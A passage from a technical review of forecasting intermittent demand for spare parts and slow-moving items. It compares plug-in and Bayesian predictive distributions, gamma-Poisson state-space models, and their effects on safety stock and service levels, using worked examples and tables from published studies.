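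Let Ŷ be the forecast for each future period. The error *k* periods ahead has two parts:

Yₖ − Ŷ = (Yₖ − μ) + (μ − Ŷ)

The first part is new in every period. The second is the same in every period, because the forecaster made one estimate of the mean and used it throughout. Over the lead time the errors therefore add up to

Σ(Yₖ − μ) + L(μ − Ŷ).

The first sum depends on future demand and the second term on past demand, so they are independent. If the forecast is unbiased, the variance of the total error is

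Lσ² + L² Var(Ŷ).

High demand in one month can offset low demand in another, but an estimate of the level that is 0.1 units too low in month one is still 0.1 units too low in month six. Forecast errors in different periods are therefore positively correlated even though the demands are independent.

If Ŷ is the average of the last *M* demands, Var(Ŷ) is σ²/*M* and the total variance is *L*σ²(1 + *L*/*M*). The factor 1 + *L*/*M* is the same as the one from the gamma posterior, but this derivation doesn't need a prior.

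Exponential smoothing gives the demand *j* periods before the latest one a weight of α(1 − α)^j. For a long history, the squares of these weights add up to α/(2 − α), so the forecast has variance Var(Ŷ) = σ² α/(2 − α). With α = 0.2 this is σ²/9, the same variance as an average of nine periods, and a longer record does not reduce it.

To calculate safety stock, the stock held above expected lead-time demand, Prak and colleagues assume that lead-time demand is normally distributed. Safety stock is then proportional to the standard deviation of the total error. They compare the correct value with two shortcuts. The first uses *L*σ² as the variance and ignores the error in the mean. The second, which they find in the textbooks that allow for forecast error, multiplies the variance of one-step forecast errors by *L*. This gives *L*σ² + *L* Var(Ŷ), but the second term should have *L*² instead of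 *L*. The table shows how much the safety stock from each shortcut must increase to reach the correct value.

| Lead time | Smoothing parameter | Increase over a stock based on demand variance | Increase over a stock based on one-step errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 8% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 15% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.1 | 15% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 29% | 22% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 43% | 32% |

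For α = 0.2 and *L* = 6, the value in the third column is √(1 + 6/9) = 1.29. The study reports safety stocks up to 30% too low, which matches the 43% increase in the last row because 1/1.43 is 0.70. The shortfall is even larger with short moving averages. With a four-period average and a lead time of six periods, the safety stock from the first shortcut would need to be 58% higher.

These percentages don't carry over exactly to small counts, because stock comes in whole units. In the worked example, the factor √(1 + 6/12) would mean 22% more safety stock, but the 99% quantile rises from 5 to 6, so the safety stock above the mean of 1.5 rises from 3.5 to 4.5 units, or 29%. The 95% quantile is 4 in both distributions, so the safety stock at that level does not change.

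An unknown σ adds to the problem. For a moving average of normal demands, Prak and colleagues show that the correct reorder level uses a quantile of Student's t-distribution with *M* − 1 degrees of freedom:

r = LŶ + t × √(Lσ̂² (1 + L/M))

Here σ̂ is the standard deviation estimated from the same *M* demands. With twelve observations, the 95% quantile of the t-distribution is 9% higher than the normal one, and the 99% quantile is 17% higher. Combined with the factor for the mean, this raises the safety stock required for a lead time of six periods by 34% for a 95% target and 43% for a 99% target. Uncertainty about the variance matters most at high service levels because it mainly makes the tails heavier.

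For a hurdle model, lead time matters in another way. Suppose the only question is whether a sale occurs, and the forecaster is unsure about its probability *p*. For a single month, averaging over *p* gives a sale with probability equal to the posterior mean of *p*, exactly as the plug-in forecast does. The uncertainty about *p* makes no difference. Over *L* months the variance of the number of months with a sale is

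L p̄ (1 − p̄) + L(L − 1) Var(p),

where p̄ is the posterior mean. The second term is zero for one month and then grows quickly. If three of twelve months had a sale and the posterior for *p* is Beta(3, 9), the chance of six months without a sale is 24%, compared with 18% for the plug-in forecast. Tests that score occurrence forecasts only one period ahead cannot detect this difference.

### Service and cost

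Holding too little stock leads to missed service targets. Prak and colleagues simulated normally distributed demand with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, used a lead time of four periods, and set reorder levels for a 95% chance of getting through each lead time without running out. With a moving average over eight periods, the shortcut based on one-step errors achieved 92%, so stock ran out in 8% of lead times instead of 5%. The shortfall was about one percentage point with 52 periods of history and reached ten points with the shortest averages.

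The cost of a forecast that is too narrow depends on the stock problem. In *A general method for addressing forecasting uncertainty in inventory models*, Prak and Teunter (2019) model the estimation errors and replace the plug-in distribution of lead-time demand with a predictive distribution. The method works with any inventory model, demand distribution and estimator. With ten observations and a stable mean, it typically saves 10% to 30% of costs. The savings are larger with fewer observations, more expensive backorders (orders that customers must wait for) or a longer lead time.

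With a trend, savings are between 50% and 80% in several of their scenarios. They are probably so much larger than for a stable mean because an error in the slope grows with the horizon. An error of δ in the monthly slope puts the forecast off by δ in the first month, 2δ in the second and 6δ in the sixth, a total of 21δ over the six months. The variance of the six-month total therefore includes 441 times the variance of the slope estimate, but only 36 times the variance of the level estimate. Few intermittent series contain enough sales to estimate a trend, so the savings for a stable mean are more relevant here.

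Anderson and colleagues give an example using 178 slow-selling titles from a small academic publisher. About half of them sold no copies in 2022. They used the 2022 sales to decide how many copies to print and the 2023 sales to calculate the profit. With a fixed printing cost of $3 a title, the profit was $419 using empirical Bayes with a full posterior, $353 using a plug-in version, and $280 using each title's raw sales rate. The order was the same at higher fixed costs. However, the two empirical Bayes versions also estimate the variation between titles differently, so the $66 gap between them is not due only to the plug-in step.

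### What a fitted dispersion parameter absorbs

So far the plug-in forecast has used only the observation variance. Fitting a variance or dispersion parameter to one-step forecast errors, as the second shortcut above does, works better because those errors already include mistakes about the level. The shortcut recovers *L* Var(Ŷ) of the missing variance *L*² Var(Ŷ), a share of 1/*L*. That is all of the missing variance for a lead time of one period, but only a sixth of it for six periods. The errors must also come from forecasts made before the demands were observed, because residuals around an average that includes those demands are too small.

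The smoothing models in the previous section also make demands within a lead time positively correlated, because they feed each simulated demand back into the level. Whether this compensates for ignoring uncertainty about the level depends on how the true level behaves. The table compares the calculations for α = 0.2 and a lead time of six periods, first with a constant true level and then with one that takes random steps. The steps have a variance of 0.05σ² per period, where σ² is the observation variance, and 0.2 is the best smoothing parameter for this case. The entries are variances of lead-time demand in multiples of σ².

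| Calculation | Constant level | Level with its own shocks |
|---|---|---|
| Level held fixed, observation variance | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Level held fixed, one-step error variance | 6.7 | 7.5 |
| Simulated demands update the level, observation variance | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Simulated demands update the level, one-step error variance | 15.8 | 17.8 |
| Correct variance | 10.0 | 17.8 |

The correct figure in the last column has three parts. Observation noise contributes 6σ². The estimate of the current level has an error variance of 0.2σ² even with an unlimited history, which contributes 7.2σ² when multiplied by 6². Future steps in the level contribute the remaining 4.55σ², because the first step affects all six periods, the second affects five, and so on.

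In that situation, a single-shock model with normal errors gives exactly the right variance, because its one-step errors have a variance of 1.25σ² and the updating spreads this over the lead time. The variance from a Poisson model stays near 14.2, about 20% too low. A negative binomial model can match the variance of the one-step errors but may still give the wrong probabilities for large demands.

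When the level is constant, the same updating makes the forecast too wide. The simulation gives 14.2 or 15.8 instead of the correct 10 because it assumes that the level moves. A plug-in forecast can therefore be too wide even though it omits the error in the current level. The law of total variance applies to comparisons between forecasts under the same model, and a wrong assumption about how the level moves can add more variance than omitting this error removes.

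Saoud, Kourentzes and Boylan (2021), in *Approximations for the Lead Time Variance*, note that the corrections for a constant mean do not extend to other demand processes. They also show that in many models, errors at different horizons are correlated even when the forecaster knows all the parameters. They instead record the error of each past forecast of total lead-time demand and use the variance of those errors directly. This captures the correlations without a formula, and in their simulations it came closer to service targets than scaling up one-step errors. The method is harder to apply to slow-moving parts because there is little data. Four years of monthly records contain only eight separate six-month periods, some without a sale.

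### Where the correction is small or misleading

A long history at a constant rate makes the correction negligible. With 60 months of data and a six-month lead time, the variance is 10% higher than in the plug-in forecast and the standard deviation 5% higher. With 120 months, the standard deviation is 2.5% higher. But Prak and colleagues observe that mean demand typically stays constant only for a limited time, and that forecasters do not know when it last changed. They think this is why moving averages and exponential smoothing are popular. Both methods are designed to limit the effective history, so uncertainty about the level stops shrinking as more data arrive.

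A poor prior can do more harm than the plug-in shortcut. For the part that sold three units in twelve months, the plug-in 99% quantile of six-month demand is 5 and the predictive quantile is 6. If the forecaster uses a prior equivalent to 24 months of data at 0.05 units a month, perhaps from a group of much slower parts, the posterior is Gamma(4.2, 36). The predictive quantile then falls to 4, making the Bayesian forecast narrower than the plug-in forecast. A prior equivalent to twelve months at one unit a month raises the quantile to 10. Estimating the prior from other items guards against such mistakes only if the items are comparable, although in simulations by Anderson and colleagues, treating different groups of items separately improved profits very little.

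The assumed demand distribution is another weak point. Goltsos, Syntetos and colleagues (2022), in *Inventory*, a review of research that combines forecasting with stock control, say that Bayesian methods cope well with few observations but depend on distributional assumptions. If the three units in the example left the warehouse in a single order, the history contains one event instead of three. If orders are Poisson and each is for three units, the predictive mean is still 1.5, but the variance is 6.75, three times the earlier figure. A Bayesian forecast from the wrong model can therefore understate the variance by more than a plug-in forecast from the right one.

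A more basic doubt is whether the added spread is correct. *Predictive Distributions in Statistics* argues that plug-in and Bayesian forecasts can both converge on the true distribution, and that it is not obvious that the Bayesian forecast's extra spread makes it more accurate before then. On this view, the Bayesian forecast has less variance but more bias, and some forecasters may prefer the opposite. For the mean of independent demands, the derivation by Prak and colleagues removes much of this doubt because it gives the same additional variance from repeated sampling alone. It does not settle the exact shape of the distribution, which for a handful of sales still depends on the prior.

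Finally, a wider distribution does not raise every quantile. For the part with three sales, the quantiles of six-month demand are:

| Quantile | Plug-in forecast | Predictive distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 |
| 90% | 3 | 4 |
| 95% | 4 | 4 |
| 99% | 5 | 6 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 7 |

At the 95% quantile, both forecasts lead to a stock of four units, but the manager expects 98.1% service under the plug-in forecast and 95.5% under the predictive distribution. The 25% quantile is lower under the predictive distribution, which matters for items that are expensive to hold compared with what they earn. Suppose a unit brings in 1 if it sells within six months and costs 0.75 to stock. The plug-in forecast gives a 78% chance of at least one sale and an expected profit of 0.03, so the manager stocks one. The predictive distribution gives a 70% chance and an expected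 loss of 0.05. Anderson and colleagues prove that, for certain high holding costs, this kind of mistake makes the plug-in policy lose money in proportion to the number of items, while the best policy earns a profit in proportion to that number.

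## Models whose uncertainty updates in closed form

For a part with a constant demand rate, updating a gamma prior only requires adding the units sold to one parameter and the number of months to the other. Statisticians call a prior conjugate if the posterior stays in the same family, as it does here. Harvey and Fernandes (1989), in *Time series models for count or qualitative observations*, kept this arithmetic but let the rate change over time by slightly reducing the weight of past data each period.

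### The gamma-Poisson model step by step

Fernandes's doctoral thesis under Harvey, *Non-Gaussian Structural Time Series Models* (1990), sets out the model in full. Suppose the level has a Gamma(*a*, *b*) distribution at the end of a month. Three steps give its distribution at the end of the next month.

1. Discount. Multiply both parameters by a discount factor ω between 0 and 1, which gives *a*′ = ω*a* and *b*′ = ω*b*. The mean *a*/*b* stays the same, but the variance is divided by ω, because the level may have moved since the last observation.
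2. Forecast. Averaging the Poisson distribution over Gamma(*a*′, *b*′) gives the same form of negative binomial distribution as in the model of Snyder and his co-authors, with *a*′ and *b*′ in place of aₜ and *b*. The chance of no sale is (*b*′/(1 + *b*′))^*a*′.
3. Update. Add the observed demand to *a*′ and add 1 to *b*′.

When ω = 1, the level is constant, so the model reduces to the constant-rate example. Fernandes starts both parameters at zero, so the distribution becomes proper at the first sale.

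The table applies these steps to the twelve-month series from the first section (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 0, 0) with ω = 0.9. At the end of month 3, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Discounting gives 1.80 and 2.44, so the forecast for month 4 has a mean of 0.74. Month 4 has no sales, so *a* stays at 1.80 and *b* rises to 3.44. Discounting these gives the values for month 5.

| Month | *a*′ | *b*′ | Forecast mean | Variance divided by mean | Chance of no sale | Actual demand |
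|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.80 | 2.44 | 0.74 | 1.41 | 54% | 0 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 3.10 | 0.52 | 1.32 | 64% | 0 |
| 6 | 1.46 | 3.69 | 0.40 | 1.27 | 70% | 0 |
| 7 | 1.31 | 4.22 | 0.31 | 1.24 | 76% | 0 |
| 8 | 1.18 | 4.70 | 0.25 | 1.21 | 80% | 1 |
| 9 | 1.96 | 5.13 | 0.38 | 1.20 | 70% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 5.51 | 0.32 | 1.18 | 74% | 4 |
| 11 | 5.19 | 5.86 | 0.89 | 1.17 | 44% | 0 |
| 12 | 4.67 | 6.18 | 0.76 | 1.16 | 50% | 0 |
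| 13 | 4.20 | 6.46 | 0.65 | 1.15 | 55% | – |

Four months without a sale reduce the forecast mean from 0.74 to 0.25. The standard deviation of the level also falls, from 0.55 to 0.23, but as a share of the mean it rises from 75% to 92%, so the forecaster is proportionally less certain of the level.

The ratio of variance to mean is 1 + 1/*b*′. Because *b*′ depends only on ω and the number of months, and not on demand, the ratio falls steadily even after the surprising sale of four units.

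### Exponential smoothing with a posterior

As the history grows, *b* approaches 1/(1 − ω). With ω = 0.9 the posterior is therefore worth at most ten months of data, however long the record. Once *b* has settled, the old value of *a* equals the old mean *m* divided by 1 − ω, and the new mean is

(ω*a* + *y*) / *b* = (1 − ω)(ω*m*/(1 − ω) + *y*) = ω*m* + (1 − ω)*y*.

This is simple exponential smoothing with smoothing parameter 1 − ω. The Harvey-Fernandes model gives the same mean forecasts as the undamped Poisson model of Snyder and his co-authors with α = 0.1, but it also gives a distribution around the level. When the history is short, its mean is a weighted average of past demands, with weights that add to one. It therefore needs no starting level, which is one of the quantities whose error the smoothing models ignore.

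Fernandes estimates the discount factor ω by maximum likelihood, then forecasts as though that value were known. In his simulations with small and moderate samples, a sizeable share of the estimates were exactly 1 although the true value was lower. A forecaster who uses such an estimate treats a moving level as constant, so the posterior for that level narrows with every month of data.

### A variance close to the mean

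The one-step variance is the mean plus the variance of the level, *a*′/*b*′ + *a*′/*b*′². In the long run *b*′ is ω/(1 − ω), so

variance / mean = 1 + 1/*b*′ = 1 + (1 − ω)/ω = 1/ω.

At ω = 0.9 the variance-to-mean ratio is only 1.11. With mean demand of 0.5 units, the chance of four or more is 0.38%, compared with 0.18% under a Poisson distribution, and the 99% quantile is 3 under both. The negative binomial example in the first section had the same mean but a ratio of 3, and its 99% quantile was 6. To reach a ratio of 3, the Harvey-Fernandes model would need ω = 1/3, which puts two-thirds of the weight on the latest month. Slow-moving items often need a stable level with large variation around it, and no value of ω gives both.

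The variance-to-mean ratio also depends on whether the discount is applied before the forecast. Fernandes applies it before, as do Ahn, Jeong and colleagues (2023) in *A Classification of Observation-Driven State-Space Count Models for Panel Data*. In their description of *fable.intermittent*, Damato and colleagues instead write the recursion as *a* ← ω*a* + *y* and *b* ← ω*b* + 1 and forecast directly from the result. The two approaches give the same mean in the long run, but the ratio in the second becomes 2 − ω because the forecast leaves out the growth in uncertainty since the last observation.

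| Discount factor | Smoothing parameter | Ratio, original model | Ratio, package as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

The difference is negligible for the slow-changing levels typical of spare parts. Damato and colleagues observe that their version often behaves much like a Poisson model, and the original would too.

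### Several periods ahead

Next month's forecast has a formula, but the forecast for the month after depends on next month's demand, which is still unknown. The two-month-ahead forecast is therefore an average of negative binomials, one for each possible demand next month. Three months ahead, the average covers every pair of possible demands in the first two months. Fernandes derives the two-step case as an infinite sum and recommends simulation for longer horizons.

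The steps are the same as in the simulation for smoothing models, except that each draw comes from a negative binomial distribution instead of a Poisson and so includes the uncertainty about the level. The effect is easy to calculate for a run of zeros, because only one path produces it. For an item with *a* = 5, *b* = 10 and ω = 0.9, mean demand is 0.5 a month and the chance of six months without a sale is 10.8%. That chance is 9.6% under the undamped Poisson model with the same mean and smoothing parameter, and 5.0% if the level stays fixed at 0.5.

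The variance does have a formula. For a long history, demand *k* months ahead has variance

(*m*/ω) × [1 + (*k* − 1)(1 − ω)²],

which for ω = 0.9 is still only 1.17 times the mean at six months. The total over six months varies more, with a variance 1.77 times its mean, because an error in the level affects every month. The undamped Poisson model gives 1.59.

In the previous section's comparison for a smoothing parameter of 0.2, the Poisson model had a lead-time variance of 14.2 instead of the correct 17.8. With ω = 0.8, the Harvey-Fernandes model gives 14.2/0.8, which is the correct value. Fernandes explains the match by showing that a discount factor of ω corresponds to random steps in the level with variance (1 − ω)²/ω times the observation variance. For ω = 0.8 this ratio is 0.05, the same as in the comparison. The model therefore includes the right amount of state uncertainty if demand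 is Poisson around a moving level, but it cannot represent variation from other causes, such as customers who order several units at once.

The moving level causes problems over long horizons. In each period the model multiplies the level by a beta-distributed random number and divides by ω. This keeps the level's expected value constant, but Ahn and colleagues prove that the variance of both the level and demand grows without limit. Fernandes notes that the logarithm of the level falls on average, and in his simulations series of more than 100 periods eventually died out when ω was below 0.8. The undamped smoothing models get stuck at zero in a similar way. Ahn and colleagues, who work on car insurance claims, add a pull towards a long-run mean, which can keep the variance bounded while preserving the negative binomial forecast.

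### The beta-negative binomial version

Harvey and Fernandes's second model for counts has a separate parameter for overdispersion. Demand is negative binomial with a fixed size parameter ν and a changing probability π, so its mean is ν(1 − π)/π. The conjugate prior for π is a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, under which mean demand is ν*b*/(*a* − 1). The discount step has to leave this mean unchanged:

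*a*′ = ω*a* + (1 − ω), *b*′ = ω*b*.

The update then adds ν to *a*′ and the observed demand to *b*′. After a long history, the mean again follows exponential smoothing with parameter 1 − ω. The one-step variance divided by the mean *m* settles at

(ν + *m*) / (ων − (1 − ω)),

provided that ων exceeds 1 − ω, since otherwise the variance is infinite. As ν grows, demand becomes Poisson around its level and the ratio returns to 1/ω.

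With ν = 1, *m* = 0.5 and ω = 0.9, the variance-to-mean ratio is 1.875. A plug-in negative binomial with the same mean and ν has a ratio of 1.5, so uncertainty about the level adds 25% to the variance, compared with 11% in the gamma-Poisson model. Highly variable demand gives less information about the level, so the same discount factor leaves more uncertainty about it.

Forecasts several periods ahead again need simulation, and Fernandes found no general formula even for their variance. The version in *fable.intermittent* discounts at the same point as the original but estimates one value of ν for the demand distribution and another for the update. When the two values differ, the update no longer follows Bayes' rule exactly, and the long-run forecast mean becomes a fixed multiple of smoothed demand.

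### Tests on computer and car parts

Fernandes illustrated the models with series such as the goals England scored against Scotland. Yelland (2009), in *Bayesian forecasting for low-count time series using state-space models*, used inventory data from the computer manufacturer Sun Microsystems on demand for optional components, which customers order in small numbers. Yelland fitted three simple state-space models with Bayesian methods and compared their full predictive distributions using scoring techniques from meteorology. Berry and West (2018), in *Bayesian forecasting of many count-valued time series*, cite this comparison as evidence for state-space approaches, including the gamma-Poisson model with a moving level.

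*A compound-Poisson Bayesian approach for spare parts inventory forecasting* (Babai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) models demand from customers who may order several units at once. Orders arrive at a Poisson rate λ, and the size of each order follows a geometric distribution with mean 1/θ. The prior for λ is exponential with a mean of one order per period, and the prior for θ is uniform between 0 and 1. The model holds both parameters constant over time and does not discount older data, although part of the paper's case for a Bayesian approach is that the failure rates of spare parts change.

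This model has no conjugate prior, and the likelihood of a whole demand history takes a lot of computation. Babai and colleagues therefore use only the total *T* over the *n* periods, which follows the same kind of distribution with rate *n*λ. The forecast still requires a numerical integral over λ and θ, but this integral takes much less computation.

The total gives little information about the number of orders. Under these priors, the posterior probability that *T* units came from *j* orders is proportional to *j* × (*n*/(*n* + 1))^*j*. For the part that sold three units in twelve months, this gives a 19% chance of one order, 34% of two and 47% of three. If the sales fell in three different months, they cannot have come from a single order, but the method cannot take this into account. The possibility of one large order also gives the forecast an infinite variance.

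The study compares this method with three others:

- a gamma-Poisson method with a constant rate, which Aronis and others proposed in 2004
- the Syntetos-Boylan approximation, with a negative binomial distribution for lead-time demand
- a bootstrap by Willemain, Smart and Schwarz, which resamples past demands and models the switching between zero and positive demand

The first test used 7,400 simulated series of 100 periods each, with constant parameters, and measured performance over the last 50 periods. With stock reviewed every period, an order has to cover the lead time plus one period. The table gives the percentage of periods without a shortage when the target was 95%.

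| Method | Lead time 1 | Lead time 3 | Lead time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-Poisson | 95.5 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Compound Poisson | 92.5 | 94.2 | 94.8 |
| Syntetos-Boylan approximation | 93.9 | 92.1 | 91.1 |
| Bootstrap | 93.9 | 92.2 | 89.7 |

The gamma-Poisson method makes almost no use of its posterior, although it looks like a success for Bayesian forecasting. Babai and colleagues choose the prior parameters so that the one-period forecast has the sample mean *m* and sample variance *v* of past demand. They then multiply the shape parameter by *L* + 1, where *L* is the lead time, which gives a negative binomial with mean (*L* + 1)*m* and variance (*L* + 1)*v*, regardless of the length of the history. Fitting a negative binomial to the data and treating periods as independent would give the same distribution without a prior.

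Its advantage over the Syntetos-Boylan approximation probably comes from averaging the whole history, which suits simulated series with constant parameters. The approximation reacts to recent demand, so its mean is less precise. The study also multiplies the approximation's one-step error variance by *L* + 1, the textbook shortcut that Prak and colleagues criticise. Service fell as the lead time grew, as their analysis predicts.

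The second test used 24 months of demand for 2,971 car parts, with 13 months for fitting, 11 for evaluation and a lead time of one month. The results for a 95% target were:

| Method | Average stock | Average backorders | Service achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma-Poisson | 10.10 | 0.28 | 94.6% |
| Compound Poisson | 15.38 | 0.16 | 98.2% |
| Syntetos-Boylan approximation | 10.04 | 0.35 | 94.0% |
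| Bootstrap | 10.62 | 0.52 | 92.3% |

The compound-Poisson method overshot its target and held about 50% more stock than the other methods, probably because of its very heavy upper tail. Comparing methods at the same stock level is fairer. With a target of 90%, the compound-Poisson method held 10.02 units and achieved 95.4%, about one percentage point more than the gamma-Poisson method achieved with the same stock.

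Few of these parts had truly sparse demand, and the longest average interval between demands was two months. For the 601 parts usually defined as intermittent but not lumpy, all four methods exceeded the 95% target and gave similar service for a given amount of stock. On the 623 lumpy parts, the compound-Poisson method did better than the other three and was the only one to reach the target, with 95.8%.

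### Separate models for occurrence and size

Berry and West build a more flexible model for supermarket sales, called a dynamic count mixture model. It is a hurdle-shifted Poisson model in which πₜ is the probability of a sale on day *t* and μₜ is the mean of the Poisson part. The log odds of a sale and the logarithm of μₜ are each a sum of time-varying latent states, such as a level, the effect of price and the effect of the day of the week.

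With several latent states, one gamma distribution no longer describes everything the forecaster is unsure about. Berry and West therefore keep only the mean and the variance matrix of the states, and fit a conjugate distribution afresh each day. For the size model, a day with a sale involves these steps:

1. Discount the states, which raises their variances, and calculate the mean *f* and variance *q* of log μₜ.
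2. Find the Gamma(α, β) distribution for μₜ whose logarithm has this mean and variance, by solving ψ(α) − log β = *f* and ψ′(α) = *q*. Here ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function, and ψ′ is the derivative of ψ.
3. Forecast the size minus one with the resulting negative binomial distribution.
4. After a sale of *y* units, replace α by α + *y* − 1 and β by β + 1, and calculate the new mean and variance of log μₜ.
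5. Pass the change back to the states, giving larger shares to those that contribute more to the uncertainty.

Suppose α and β are both 2, so the expected size of a sale is two units. The logarithm of μ then has a mean of −0.27 and a variance of 0.64. A sale of four units changes the parameters to 5 and 3, which gives the logarithm a mean of 0.41 and a variance of 0.22. If the level is the only state, these are its new mean and variance. If the model also has price and weekday effects, the increase of 0.68 in the mean is split among the level and those effects.

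The occurrence model works the same way with a beta distribution, and it updates every day. The size model updates only on days with a sale, so uncertainty about sizes grows during a run of zeros. For forecasts over several days, Berry and West simulate whole paths, as Fernandes did.

A shifted Poisson distribution can still be too narrow for the demand sizes. Berry and West therefore add a random effect to log μₜ, which is an independent shock each day. A second discount factor ρ sets the shock's variance to *q*(1 − ρ)/ρ, which raises the total variance of log μₜ from *q* to *q*/ρ. If the Poisson part has a mean of 9 and *q* is 0.02, the forecast variance is 10.6 without the random effect and, if the mean stays at 9, 16.7 with ρ = 0.2.

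This separates the two roles that ω combines in the Harvey-Fernandes gamma-Poisson model. The distinction matters most for lead-time demand, because daily shocks partly cancel over several days but an error in the level does not.

### Results for supermarket pasta

Berry and West tested the model on pasta sales at one US supermarket. Every day for a year, they forecast up to 14 days ahead using 5,000 simulated paths. One spaghetti product sold 0.9 units a day on average and nothing on 52% of days. Its forecast intervals were slightly too wide. The 50% interval for the next day covered about 57% of outcomes, though some excess coverage is unavoidable with such small counts.

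The store's best-selling spaghetti averaged 9.6 units a day and had no sales on 1.6% of days. The forecasts already included uncertainty about the level, but their intervals were still too narrow at every horizon, mainly because the model missed occasional days with very high sales. Adding a random effect with ρ = 0.2, a value chosen from the first year of data, brought coverage close to its target.

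Individual items often sell too little to reveal a weekly pattern, even when shoppers clearly prefer certain days. Berry and West estimate the pattern from total spaghetti sales, using a normal state-space model for the logarithm of the total. They draw many values of the day-of-week effect from this model and run each item's forecast once for every draw, so the item's forecast also includes uncertainty about the shared pattern. Each item has its own coefficient for how strongly it follows the pattern. After each day, draws that predicted the item's sales well get more weight.

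They compared this approach with separate weekly patterns for each item, training the models on 100 days and testing them on the next 100. The table shows how much the shared pattern reduced average errors over horizons of 1 to 14 days for four of the 17 spaghetti items.

| Item | Mean daily sales | Days without a sale | Squared error | Absolute error | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
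| C | 9.5 | 1% | 6% | 2.8% | 7% |
| D | 3.2 | 15% | 6% | 4% | 7% |
| E | 2.4 | 19% | 3% | 1.2% | 11% |
| F | 0.1 | 91% | 4% | 0% | 3% |

Forecasts for item F, the only strongly intermittent item, improved least on the ranked probability score. Their absolute error did not change because both versions had a median forecast of zero every day.

These figures are probably optimistic. For each item, error measure and horizon, Berry and West report the best result from four values of ρ, but a forecaster could not have known in advance which value would do best. They did this for both versions, so the comparison is fair, but the gains may differ if ρ is fixed beforehand. Both versions are also Bayesian and carry state uncertainty forward, so the gains measure the benefit of sharing a weekly pattern. The study does not include a plug-in model, so it cannot show how much the posterior itself helps.

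Computing time grows only in proportion to the number of items, which matters to a retailer that needs new forecasts for thousands of products every day. This speed depends on keeping the discount factors fixed. Berry and West set them at 0.999 for occurrence and 0.99 for size, based on earlier analyses, and the forecasts leave out any uncertainty about them. Inferring a posterior for the discount factors would end the closed-form updating and usually require MCMC, which approximates a posterior by drawing samples from it.

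## Priors on smoothing parameters and the cost of sampling

MCMC works with any prior, so a forecaster can also put priors on the quantities that the smoothing models fix at point estimates. In the undamped negative binomial model of Snyder et al., these are the smoothing parameter α, the starting level μ₁ and the constant *b*, which sets the overdispersion. These three numbers and past demand determine every later level, so the posterior has only three dimensions however long the history is.

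### One simulated future per draw

A beta distribution suits α, which lies between 0 and 1, and gamma distributions suit μ₁ and *b*, which are positive. For any trial values, the recursion gives the likelihood. Multiplying it by the prior density gives the height of the posterior, up to a constant. The simplest MCMC method, the Metropolis algorithm, needs only these heights:

1. Start from any values of α, μ₁ and *b*.
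2. Propose a small random change and calculate the height at the new values.
3. Move there if the height is greater. If it is lower, move with probability equal to the new height divided by the old one, and otherwise stay.
4. Repeat thousands of times, discard the early values, which still depend on the starting point, and keep the rest as draws.

In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. For each draw, the forecaster runs the recursion through the history to get a current level, then simulates one future path with that draw's α and *b*. Four thousand draws give four thousand lead-time totals, whose quantiles are the forecast. Averaging the draws first and simulating from the average would produce the plug-in forecast again.

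### How little a sparse series says about α

The twelve-month series from the first section (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 4, 0, 0) shows why the prior on α matters. To simplify the arithmetic, let μ₁ be 0.5 and *b* be 1, which makes the variance of demand twice its mean.

| α | Likelihood relative to α = 0 | Forecast mean for month 13 | Standard deviation of demand over the next six months |
|---|---|---|---|
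| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 3.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 4.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 5.3 |

The best-fitting value of α is 0, because each sale came when smoothing would have lowered the level below 0.5. But the usual 95% interval, which includes every value with at least 15% of the maximum likelihood, runs from 0 to 0.2. Over this range, the standard deviation of six-month demand nearly doubles. Three sales provide little information about α, because the evidence comes mainly from what follows a sale. The larger α is, the more sales it predicts soon afterwards.

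The next table shows posteriors for three priors. The two beta priors come from published notebooks for NumPyro, a Python tool that samples from the posterior of a model the user writes. Beta(2, 20) is from *Croston's Method for Intermittent Time Series Forecasting in NumPyro*, and Beta(10, 40) is from *Hacking the TSB Model for Intermediate Time Series*.

| Prior for α | Prior mean | Posterior mean | Standard deviation of six-month demand |
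|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3.5 |
| Beta(2, 20) | 0.09 | 0.07 | 3.1 |
| Beta(10, 40) | 0.20 | 0.17 | 4.2 |

All three forecasts are wider than the plug-in forecast at α = 0, which has a standard deviation of 2.4. However, the difference in spread between the forecasts from the two published priors is larger than the difference between the narrower of those forecasts and the plug-in forecast.

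The prior can still outweigh a few years of data. In Svetunkov's obsolescence example, 45 months gave an estimate of 0.10 with an interval from 0 to 0.29, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.097. The Beta(10, 40) prior has a standard deviation of 0.056, so if both are roughly normal, the prior carries three times the weight of the data.

### Bayesian Croston and Teunter-Syntetos-Babai code

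The notebook *Zero-Inflated TSB Model* simulates Poisson demand with a mean of 0.3 and fits a Bayesian version of the Teunter-Syntetos-Babai method to the first 68 periods. Twenty of these periods have sales, 17 of them for a single unit. The smoothing parameter for sizes has a Beta(10, 60) prior, with a mean of 0.143 and a standard deviation of 0.042. Its posterior has a mean of 0.144 and a standard deviation of 0.041, so the data added almost no information about this parameter.

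The smoothing parameter for occurrence did move, to a mean of 0.245, but this is probably an artefact. The code updates the probability of a sale with each period's demand before scoring the forecast for that period, which favours a high smoothing parameter.

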